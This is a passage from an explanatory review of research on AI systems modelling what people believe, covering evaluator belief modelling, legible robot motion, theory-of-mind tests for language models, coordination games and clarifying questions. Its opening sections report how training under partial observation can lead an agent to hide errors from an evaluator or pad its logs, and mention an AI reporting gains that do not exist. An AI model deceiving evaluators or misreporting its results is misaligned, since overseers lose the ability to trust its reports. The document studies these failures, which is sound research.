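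Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Some software installs silently when all goes well. If the evaluator thinks silence means the agent skipped the job, training can teach it to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. They prove that an agent whose behaviour looks best to the evaluator but isn't best must show at least one of these two failures, provided that what she sees depends only on what happened and not on chance.

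A machine that knew what the evaluator believed could interpret her judgements better, because it would apply her approval to what she thought had happened rather than to what actually happened. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two installation tasks in simulations with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs were known. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three of the four versions, though they attributed one of those three to luck.

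Knowing the evaluator's beliefs cannot fix the remaining failure. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so her judgement reflects an average of the two cases. A machine could infer that she places a high value on successes with the errors discarded and little on ordinary ones, and this would fit every judgement she makes. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the ambiguity. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about her beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her values.

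### Modelling what the evaluator believed

In that study, a belief is a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with a short list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole:

real value = Σ amount of the feature × how much she cares about it

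her score = Σ amount she believes is there × how much she cares about it

Only the amounts differ between the two lines. If the machine knows both sets of amounts, it can use her scores to work out how much she cares about each feature, then apply this to what really happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A machine that knew the evaluators thought they had seen a grasp would have learned that they wanted grasping.

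Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 1 to a piece of code that is valid but has a security hole she hasn't noticed. The score shows only that she values validity at 1. As far as the machine can tell, she might like security holes. She then gives another valid piece a score of −4 because she notices its security hole. The difference shows that she values a hole at −5, so the first piece was also worth −4 to her. The scores are invented, but the example follows one from Lang and Forré, in which adding one piece of code that the evaluator understands correctly removes the ambiguity, although she still misjudges another. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features she believes she has seen, taken in suitable combinations, cover every feature that the machine's behaviour could have.

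The method depends on strong assumptions. The value of an outcome has to be a weighted sum of its features, so a security hole counts the same in a toy program as in a bank's software. In the main version, the evaluator can express her judgement as an exact number. The machine must also know which features matter to her, how much of each is present and how much she believes is present. In the code example, it has to know that she missed one hole and saw the other. If it assumed she had seen both, her two scores would contradict each other.

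Lang and Forré accept that nobody could specify a person's beliefs so exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and scores that the true one allows and no ambiguity remains in it. But a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so removing that ambiguity generally takes a wider range of examples. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, since other researchers have translated some of these into concepts people understand. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to others.

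Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to Lang and Forré's proposal, which assumes the link between values and behaviour that observation alone can't provide. Lang and Forré themselves describe a trivial model whose only feature is "goodness". It fits any evaluator perfectly, but nobody could specify it without already knowing what the evaluator wants.

### Correcting the person's model

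A machine can also act so that people form the right beliefs about it, which leaves it with less to infer. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes several ways to do this. One, from her 2013 work with Siddhartha Srinivasa, is legible motion, which makes the robot's goal clear to someone watching. The robot assumes that the observer uses inverse planning, and it chooses the motion that will make its true goal seem most probable to the observer. For example, a robot arm reaching for the right-hand of two bottles swings further to the right than it needs to. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, people identified the arm's goal sooner when it moved this way.

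A related method makes the rest of a plan easy to guess from its beginning. The shortest plan may start with a step that several good plans share, so the robot may choose a slightly longer one whose first step leaves only one sensible way to continue. Dragan reports that people coordinated more easily with robots that planned this way. In both methods, the designers added a reward for clarity. Dragan would prefer clarity to follow from the task itself, since a partner who understands the robot can help it more, but planning that way takes more computation.

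People make the same trade-off when they design things for each other. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze so that a newcomer could work out which key opened which door. In one maze, the tray that gave the shortest route was equally far from two doors, while a slightly less convenient tray pointed more clearly to the right one. The designers were divided between the two trays. Across all mazes, a model that weighed clarity against walking distance correlated with their choices at 0.95, compared with 0.32 for a model that used only distance.

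Another 50 people saw the most common arrangements and judged which door each key opened. Distance alone predicted their judgments with a correlation of 0.91, and assuming a helpful designer raised it only to 0.95. Clear design may therefore help even users who don't think about why the designer arranged things that way.

A robot's movement can show where it is going, but movement is a poor way to show that an assistant has not read a file. The assistant needs to state what it has and hasn't seen, for example in a line above the message box that reads "Can see: this folder, your screen". Suppose this line raises the share of users who know that the assistant sees the screen from 80 to 95 per cent. With the earlier figures, the assistant's error rate on vague requests then falls from 26 to 14 per cent. If each mistake takes a minute to undo and half of all requests are vague, the line saves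 an average of 3.6 seconds per request, which is worthwhile if users spend two seconds reading it each time. If 90 per cent of users already knew, the line would save only 1.2 seconds, less than the time spent reading it, and the assistant would do better to show it once and then rely on inference.

Inference also helps little when the machine knows less than the person thinks. If the manager wrongly believes the assistant can see her screen, it can infer at most that she probably means the open file. It still doesn't know which file that is, so it has to tell her it can't see the screen or ask which file she means. A machine that knows more than she thinks is in a better position, because it has all the information it needs to see the situation as she does.

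Users have to read statements of this kind, remember them and apply them while writing, and the experiments on perspective-taking suggest that people often fail to apply them. More detail isn't always better, since a machine that reports everything it has looked at resembles the agent with the unwanted long logs. The statements also have to be true. Lang and colleagues don't analyze the case in which a system itself tells people the results of its actions, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and reports gains that don't exist. A line about what the assistant can see is therefore safer if the surrounding software generates it from the actual permissions than if the model writes it.

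A designer can sometimes change the machine to fit what people believe. If most users think that an assistant's memory ends when they close the window, the designer can make it forget at that point, and those users will be right without having to read an explanation. *What should AI forget?* (2026) takes a similar approach for privacy reasons, asking what an AI system should leave out of its memory by default. But users who want continuity then have to explain themselves again, and several of Zhang and colleagues' participants valued memory because it spared them that.

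## Whether language models keep track of who knows what

A language model that works as the manager's assistant reads about the files and about what she has seen of them in the same text. To use her beliefs, it has to keep them separate from the facts. Suppose a colleague saved the final version of a report after she last opened the folder. The model could then show three different abilities. It could answer a question about her belief, such as whether she knows that a final version exists. It could predict what she will do, such as tell a client that the report is still a draft. It could also archive the draft when she writes "archive the report", without anyone asking it about her beliefs.

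Most tests of theory of mind in language models use questions, so they measure answers and predictions. Cooperation depends on what the model does, and a model can act badly after answering every question correctly.

### Familiar stories and altered ones

Researchers first gave models false-belief stories like the one about Sally's marble. In 2023, Kosinski reported that large language models could pass these tests and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in the models on its own. Ullman replied in the same year that GPT-3 failed when he made changes to the stories that would seem trivial to a person. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of tests. By then it was clear that a model's success depended a good deal on the test and its wording.

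Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether this makes models harder to mislead. Ullman's stories are public and may be in training data, so the researchers wrote 14 new questions on the same principles. A model earned a full mark if its answer and explanation were right, and half a mark if the explanation came close or the model corrected itself.

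Claude scored 10 out of 14 with its reasoning switched on and 7 with it off. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which are reasoning models, scored 9 or 9.5. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on the label and reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer on the grounds that Jake had put the toys in himself. De Haan and colleagues think such reversals suggest that the model could already solve the problem, and that reasoning mainly helps it find the solution more reliably.

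Almost every model failed on two of the seven kinds of altered story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is now in plain view, so Adu should see it as soon as he comes back, but Claude answered that he would look on the chest. The researchers suspect that models fail here because they can't picture the room. Claude's written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, since it described the story as "a classic false belief task" and then gave the standard answer to such tasks.

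### Answering and acting

A model may also need to know what someone used to believe. If the manager asked for "the report" at nine and discovered the final version at ten, her meaning depends on what she believed at nine. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models can recover such earlier beliefs. They used a language model to generate two-character conversations with a planned change of mind partway through. In one, a customer assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. Six models answered 5,794 four-option multiple-choice questions about these conversations.

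On average, the models were right 63.9 per cent of the time about what a character believed after the change, but only 27.7 per cent about what the character had believed before it. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Even the best model overall dropped from 71.3 to 40.9 per cent. Two small models scored 12.1 and 15.6 per cent on the earlier beliefs, well below chance, so they must have favoured a wrong option, most likely the new belief, which is among the choices in the paper's example. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the way recent information makes older information harder for people to recall, but they did not test any people. The six models were also already old in 2026.

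Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared how well models answer questions about a situation with how well they bring it about. They asked models to make characters believe something by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about her marble, for example, a model would have to send her out before moving it. Six models attempted 600 of these tasks, and 40 people did 15 each. For every task, the models also answered questions about a story in which the characters already held the intended beliefs, and passed only if they got every question right.

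The table gives the results for the four stronger models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Passed the questions | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

For the first three, correct answers predicted successful action poorly. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering and acting, but in 74 tasks it achieved the goal and failed the questions, so testing a model only with questions can also underestimate its ability. Only GPT-5 outperformed the human participants, who did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participants used a click-and-drag display instead of text commands and had to pass two easy trial tasks to take part.

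Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital, with a spread of about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. With only 120 tasks in each setting, chance could account for much of GPT-5's spread, so this is weak evidence that its ability is more fragile.

The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them without considering what it is trying to do. Conversation partners consider each other's aims, so each also has to think about what the other knows about them.

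### Four words and three states of knowledge

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this at Google with a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. Two copies of a language model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The list always has a word for each profession, a word loosely related to both and a common word related to neither, although the prompt doesn't explain this.

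| State of knowledge | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The partner is a surgeon and knows the tailor's profession | The partner is a tailor and knows the surgeon's profession | stitches |
| Asymmetric | The partner is a surgeon and doesn't know the tailor's profession | The partner knows the surgeon's profession, but the surgeon doesn't know the partner's | scalpel |
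| Zero knowledge | Neither player knows the other's profession | Neither player knows the other's profession | bicycle |

When each player knows the other's profession, "stitches" is a natural choice, because "fabric" or "scalpel" would favour one player for no reason. When only the tailor knows both professions, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring but knows that the partner is aware of the surgeon's profession, so "scalpel" is the sensible choice. The tailor should work this out and choose it over "fabric". When neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expect both players to disregard their own and choose "bicycle".

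The main strength of the design is that the words and professions stay the same while the players' knowledge changes. A model that always chooses the word linking the two professions will do well in the symmetric state, perhaps without taking its partner into account, but it will fail in the other two states.

The study used ten scenarios, three states of knowledge and three prompts. One prompt only asked for a word, another told the model to think step by step, and the third told it to think about what each player knew about the other. Each of the 14 models therefore played 90 games, 1,260 in all.

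Gemini 3.1 Pro and its copy agreed on the expected word almost every time in the symmetric and asymmetric states, with every prompt. Most other models did so in fewer than half of the symmetric games and in about 20 to 30 per cent of the asymmetric ones. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models agreed on it in 10 to 30 per cent of games with the prompt about knowledge, and nearly all failed with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in this state without the prompt about knowledge. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6 per cent of the time.

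The main error was to treat private knowledge as shared. In the asymmetric games, the player who knew both professions usually caused the failure. One tailor began its reasoning by claiming, contrary to the prompt, that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, and ended by choosing "fabric". In the zero-knowledge games, players tended to choose the word for their own profession, as if their partner could see why that word mattered. But some pairs chose badly even though both players had correctly described what the other knew.

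### How far to trust the game

Rocca and colleagues set the expected words in advance and counted matches on any other word separately. Their reasoning is convincing for the asymmetric state but weaker for the zero-knowledge state, because both players can see the list. "Stitches" goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", so two players could settle on it without knowing anything about each other. They could also both choose the first word in alphabetical order. In the ten published scenarios, that rule would win every game but produce the expected word in only six. The scoring doesn't account for the weaker models' failures, which mostly came from a player choosing the word for its own profession, but it could understate the ability of a pair that finds another way to match.

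Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored best, also wrote the scenarios and judged the players' written reasoning. Its judgements can't have raised its coordination scores, which depend only on whether two words match. But it may have had an advantage in recognizing which word in its own lists was intended for both professions. The error analysis depends entirely on its judgements, which the researchers checked only informally.

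The sample is also small. Each model played each combination of scenario, state and prompt once, so a success rate of 20 per cent with one prompt means two games out of ten. Two of the ten scenarios involve a tailor and a surgeon and share most of their words.

No people played the game, so nobody knows how they would score. Rocca and colleagues leave a human comparison to future work. It could change how the results look, since adults also make mistakes about what a partner can see. The study describes a gap between frontier models and weaker ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was its only full-sized frontier model. The others were a lightweight model from the same family and open models with at most 31 billion parameters. Stronger models have appeared since the study came out in July 2026. Every model also played with a copy of itself, which may make agreement easier than with a different partner.

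### Agreement without thinking about a partner

Two copies of a model tend to find the same things obvious, so they can agree without reasoning about each other. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, provide evidence of this. They gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham in their experiments on focal points. Depending on the instructions, players simply picked an answer from a list, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to match a partner. The score was

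number of options × probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer

so random choices score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with four options scores 4.

In the main comparison, seven open models agreed with each other more than people did when the instruction was just to pick. The models' answers varied less, and thoughts about a partner can't explain this because the instruction didn't mention one. When the aim was to match a partner, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Aharon and colleagues attribute this gap to cultural cues that people recognized and the models missed, while the models leaned towards options in the middle.

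More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, the open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer and more elaborate argument, then chose the first option in the list. Because the researchers shuffled the options, partners who saw different orders would match no more often than chance if they both did this. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' agreement to the human level or above, but asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. The score still measures only agreement among models. If every model chose 50 and every person chose 1, both groups would get perfect scores even though no model matched a person.

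One of their games did test a model's choices against people's. Two players each decide who should get the disks on a board, without communicating. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Playing against the recorded choices of university students, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. This behaviour is useful in a partner, but a rule about distance can produce it, so it is not evidence that the model considered what the students believed.

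### Hints that only one partner should understand

A speaker who wants only some listeners to understand her can't rely on what everyone finds obvious. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested this with a game based on the board game Dixit. Four players hold picture cards, and one of them gives a clue to one of her cards. She scores only if some, but not all, of the other players identify it. In 100 games among seven models, 52 to 76 per cent of each model's clues were so obvious that everyone identified the card. GPT-5's clue for a dragon with several heads was "Too many heads of department".

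In another version, two copies of a model had read stories that their two opponents had not, and each copy knew which player had read the same stories. A clue that alluded to a story could therefore make sense only to the partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, hinted at a picture of a turkey by alluding to a story with a Thanksgiving dinner. With these shared stories, the strongest models gave 30 to 50 per cent fewer obvious clues, but they still earned only about half of the points available to the player giving the clue. Many clues referred to a story but also described the picture so plainly that the opponents could identify it without knowing the story.

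Ahuja and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same stories without telling either model that the other had them. The models could remember the last three rounds, so they had some chance of finding out that they shared the stories.

| Model | Knew who shared the stories | Clues that used a story | Reasoning that showed awareness of sharing | Average score for giving clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
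| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories. Gemini kept using them and scored slightly higher than before, although its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned that another player might know them. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the stories influenced Gemini's clues without Gemini working out why they might be useful. Written reasoning is an imperfect record because models sometimes leave out what affected their answers. Even so, someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that Gemini had worked out what knowledge it shared with its partner.

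### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model while it answers. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use the same internal components to reason about beliefs and to work out what speakers convey beyond their words. On Grice's account, the second task depends on the first, so a model that handles both in the way he described should use some of the same components for both.

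They first tested 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions about implied meaning. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its score on implied meaning better than general language tests did.

Better models tend to be better at most things, so the researchers also intervened in 20 of the models. They compared how each model's units, the individual values that its layers compute, responded to stories about mental states and to control stories. In one belief story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a printed bus timetable goes out of date. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first is about what somebody believes. The researchers then zeroed the units that best separated the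 two kinds of story, never more than 1 per cent of the total, and ran the tests again.

Switching off the units that had distinguished the stories lowered accuracy on questions about theory of mind and implied meaning, and lowered it more than switching off the same number of other units. Scores on general language tests did not reliably drop. These results are what one would expect if the two kinds of reasoning share components.

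Other results make this conclusion less secure. The drop on implied meaning was not reliably larger than the change on the general language tests. The researchers had also used stories about communicative intentions to identify units that should matter most for implied meaning, but switching these off did not have the predicted effect. Switching off the belief units did a similar amount of harm to the models' ability to track objects as their states change. A false-belief story also requires this ability, since the reader must remember where the keys were and where they are now. The shared units may therefore track changing facts in general, whether or not anyone has beliefs about them. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

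### From passing tests to cooperating with people

The argument that a model understands what people know because it passes these tests assumes that it does pass them. That assumption is now hard to dispute for ordinary false-belief stories, since the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested got nearly all of them right. It is less secure for altered stories and for beliefs that someone has since given up.

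Its weakest assumption is that a model can't pass without keeping track of beliefs. A model can also reach the right answer by recognizing a familiar plot or through a habit it shares with its copy. But some listeners in Rubio-Fernández's version of the director task took shortcuts too, and this doesn't show that they lacked a theory of mind. Likewise, a shortcut makes a model's pass poor evidence of the ability but doesn't show that the ability is absent. Failures call for similar caution, since adults with a sound theory of mind make errors in the director task.

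Another premise is that a model that answers well will also act well. Slater and colleagues' results contradict this for three of their stronger models and support it for GPT-5. The researchers suggest that training models to act as agents may explain the difference. If so, the premise may be more likely to hold for newer models, but it needs testing for each one.

In these studies, every partner was another model, a scripted character or a record of choices that people had made earlier. The results therefore don't show how well the models would work with live human partners, who have different habits from a copy of the model and may find different things obvious.

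Some would add that even perfect behaviour falls short of real understanding. De Haan and colleagues set this question aside and treat reliably acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. This standard is enough for someone choosing an assistant, as long as the behaviour stays reliable with new wording and new partners.

Better evidence would come from real partners who know different things but use the same words. In the office example, experimenters could show every participant the draft and half of them the final version as well. Each participant would want the assistant to archive the latest version they knew about. The assistant would have a record of who had opened which file, and the experimenters would compare equal numbers of participants from each half who wrote exactly "archive the report". An assistant that always chose the newest file would be right half the time,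 however capable it was otherwise.

A model would do better with the shortcut of choosing whichever file a person had opened last. To rule this out, the experimenters should have some participants who had seen both files reopen the draft before writing the request. Testing human assistants with the same record would show what score to expect. The experimenters could also show some participants the final version only after they had sent the request, to see whether the model still archived the file they had meant when they wrote it.

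## Acting on an incomplete request or asking first

Even an assistant that keeps perfect track of who knows what will sometimes be unsure what a request means. When the manager writes "archive the report" and could mean either file, the assistant can archive the more likely one, ask her which she means, or take a step that suits both readings, such as copying both files to the archive and leaving the originals in place.

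### What a question is worth

The assistant should ask when the expected gain from the answer is greater than the cost of the question, which includes the manager's time and the interruption. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. Suppose that success is worth 1, a mistake is worth −L, and the likelier reading is right with probability p. Then

value of acting now = p − (1 − p) × L

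gain from a clear answer = 1 − value of acting now = (1 − p) × (1 + L)

These calculations are new and use invented values. When 80 per cent of users thought the assistant could see their screen, the request meant the final version with probability 0.74. If archiving the right file is worth 1 and archiving the wrong one is worth −1, archiving the final version without asking is worth 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Asking first is therefore better if the inconvenience of the question counts for less than 0.52.

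Now suppose she writes "delete the report", and deleting the wrong file is worth −5. Acting is then worth −0.56, so asking is better than acting if the question subtracts less than 1.56 from the value of the outcome. If the assistant can also leave both files alone, at a value of 0, asking is the best option only if the question subtracts less than 1.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of comparison for agents built on language models. Many existing agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. If the penalty for asking is 0.6, the assistant should archive without asking but ask before deleting, even though its confidence is 0.74 in both cases.

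These sums hold only if the manager answers truthfully and clearly. Suppose she names the right file only 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because the file names are similar. Archiving the file she names is then worth 0.8, and the gain from asking falls from 0.52 to 0.32. If she were right less than 74 per cent of the time, the assistant would do best to archive the final version whatever she said, so there would be no gain from asking.

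Often the assistant can also act and report what it did. Suppose it archives the final version, tells her so and offers an undo button. If she notices every mistake and correcting one lowers the value of the outcome by 0.2, the expected value of acting is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.8, or about 0.95. Asking first is then better only if the question lowers the value by less than about 0.05. If she notices only half the mistakes, the expected value of acting falls to 0.71, and asking first is better if the question lowers the value by less than 0.29.

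### Combining words and actions

All of this depends on p, which a working assistant has to estimate from what the person says and does. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that does so in an assistance game with language added. Their method has four steps:

1. For each possible goal, the program works out a joint plan for the person and the assistant. It assumes that she follows her part with noisy rationality and expects the assistant to do the rest.
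2. It predicts what she might say. From the next steps of the plan it keeps the important actions, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door, and assumes that she mentions a few of them. A language model then scores how likely her sentence is as a way of saying that.
3. It updates the probability of each goal and plan from her words and actions together: P(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan).
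4. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, averaged over all the goals and plans that are still possible.

Suppose a player's steps fit only the yellow and blue gems, and her request fits only the blue and green ones. Either piece of evidence alone leaves a probability of one half that she wants the blue gem, but together they make it certain.

Step 3 uses only the person's actions. Ying and colleagues had earlier modelled an onlooker, who can reasonably count the robot's moves as evidence too. If the robot did the same, it might assume the person had planned for it to stand still, and conclude that she didn't need help.

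Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems in the gem mazes and 25 in a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, so the assistant has to work out that she needs three of each. For the mazes, 100 people judged which gems the player might want and how the robot should help. The method's output correlated with their average judgements at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help.

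The table gives the average probability each method assigned to the true goal and how often the help it chose was among the best options.

| Method | Mazes: true goal | Mazes: right help | Household: true goal | Household: right help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Human judges | 0.67 | 83% | not tested | not tested |

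Assistants that took the instruction literally, without considering her goal, chose the right help about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, scored 39 per cent in the mazes after seeing only the last frame of each scene. These comparisons with language models are now out of date, but the words-only and actions-only rows are still informative because they come from the same program with one kind of evidence removed.

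The tests favored the method in other ways. The person was simulated and generally followed a joint plan, as the method assumes, and the program could check every possible goal because there were never more than a dozen. Like Ying and colleagues' model, the method cannot account for the person's false beliefs.

The assistant's handling of uncertainty is still useful. In one maze, the player asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. One door leads to both of the gems she might want, so the assistant opens that one without needing to find out which gem she is after. In another maze, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, so the assistant brings both.

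Sometimes no such step exists, and the assistant should ask. This assistant can't ask, because in step 4 it chooses each action as if it will learn the goal immediately afterwards, which gives asking no value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave asking questions to future work.

### How often language models ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how often people and GPT-3.5 show three signs of grounding in conversation: requests for clarification, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 300 conversations in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write its own reply at each of that person's turns, given the conversation so far. The model's replies were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain these signs. In the emotional support conversations,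 people asked for clarification in 3 per cent of their turns and the model never did.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of people using chatbots for their own purposes with dialogues in which a human played the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with the chatbots and 3 per cent of their turns with the human assistants. In about one chat session in ten, the user repeated or corrected a request from the previous half hour.

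Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In one set of logs, 12 per cent of users' opening turns showed a misunderstanding, but after a turn that showed one, the next turn had a 30 per cent chance of showing another. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, though hard requests would produce the same pattern.

Shaikh and colleagues report that the chatbots asked for clarification in 2 per cent of turns, compared with 6 per cent for users. The human assistants also asked in only 2 per cent of their turns, so these figures don't show that chatbots ask less often than an assistant should. The human assistants may have had clearer requests, though, since the collections of conversations cover somewhat different tasks. Follow-up questions are better evidence of a gap between chatbots and human assistants, because users asked nearly 16 times as many as the chatbots but only 1.7 times as many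 as the human assistants.

The same researchers built a test from 1,740 opening requests, in which a model should clarify, follow up or just answer, depending on what the user was likely to do next. Models of the time scored 23 per cent on average, below the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They almost always just answered, so they were right 96 per cent of the time when only an answer was required and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. The standard is debatable, because it requires a clarifying question after "What causes tailbone pain?", where many people would prefer a list of common causes.

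### When the details arrive one at a time

If a model answers too soon, the user can still supply the missing information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models then recover. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and a later piece adds that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before seeing that piece will say three hours instead of the correct five.

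Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39 per cent lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The same pieces in a single message gave 95 per cent of the original performance, so splitting the text did not cause the drop. The models could still do the tasks, since their best attempts were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than the rest.

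Laban and colleagues found that models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a full solution early, and then rely on it too heavily. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it received the original instruction.

Few people would reveal a request in pieces as small as the simulated users did, although two models also became unreliable when the researchers tested them with only two pieces. In other ways the simulated users were easier to deal with than real people, because they never wandered off the subject and always supplied enough information in the end. Laban and colleagues therefore think that real conversations would go worse.

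### Agents that have to notice what is missing

A chatbot that guesses wrong produces a poor answer, but an agent that can change files may do damage before anyone sees the mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that some of these errors cannot be undone.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they need to ask. Each of its 300 software and database tasks had three to five gaps, made by removing, blurring or contradicting necessary information. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick" pit stops without a definition of quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap. The table shows how often frontier models from early 2026 succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and what share of the gaps they asked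 about.

| Model and task | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% |

Success falls so far partly because missing one gap can fail the whole task. If an agent has a 0.61 probability of finding each gap, independently of the others, it finds all four only 14 per cent of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never complete without asking. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents often fail to recognize when they need to ask, but they don't show how often asking is necessary in ordinary work.

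Asking everything at the start would not solve the problem. When Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about dropped from 61 to 11 per cent. Many gaps become visible only after work has begun, and by then an answer may be worth less. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the loss as a limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work that already depends on the missing detail)

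Researchers measured how the value of missing information changes during a task by giving it to agents at different points. In one set of tasks, agents that didn't know the goal succeeded 40 per cent of the time, counting the best of three attempts. Success rose to 78 per cent when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50 per cent at three tenths, and learning it after seven tenths didn't help. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point.

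Gulati and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that any answer after the halfway point does more harm than never asking. A late answer about data did hurt, but one about the goal made almost no difference. In software repair, learning a missing rule 90 per cent of the way through still raised the success rate from 56 to 68 per cent.

They also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came about halfway through on average, much too late to learn the goal.

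### What training rewards

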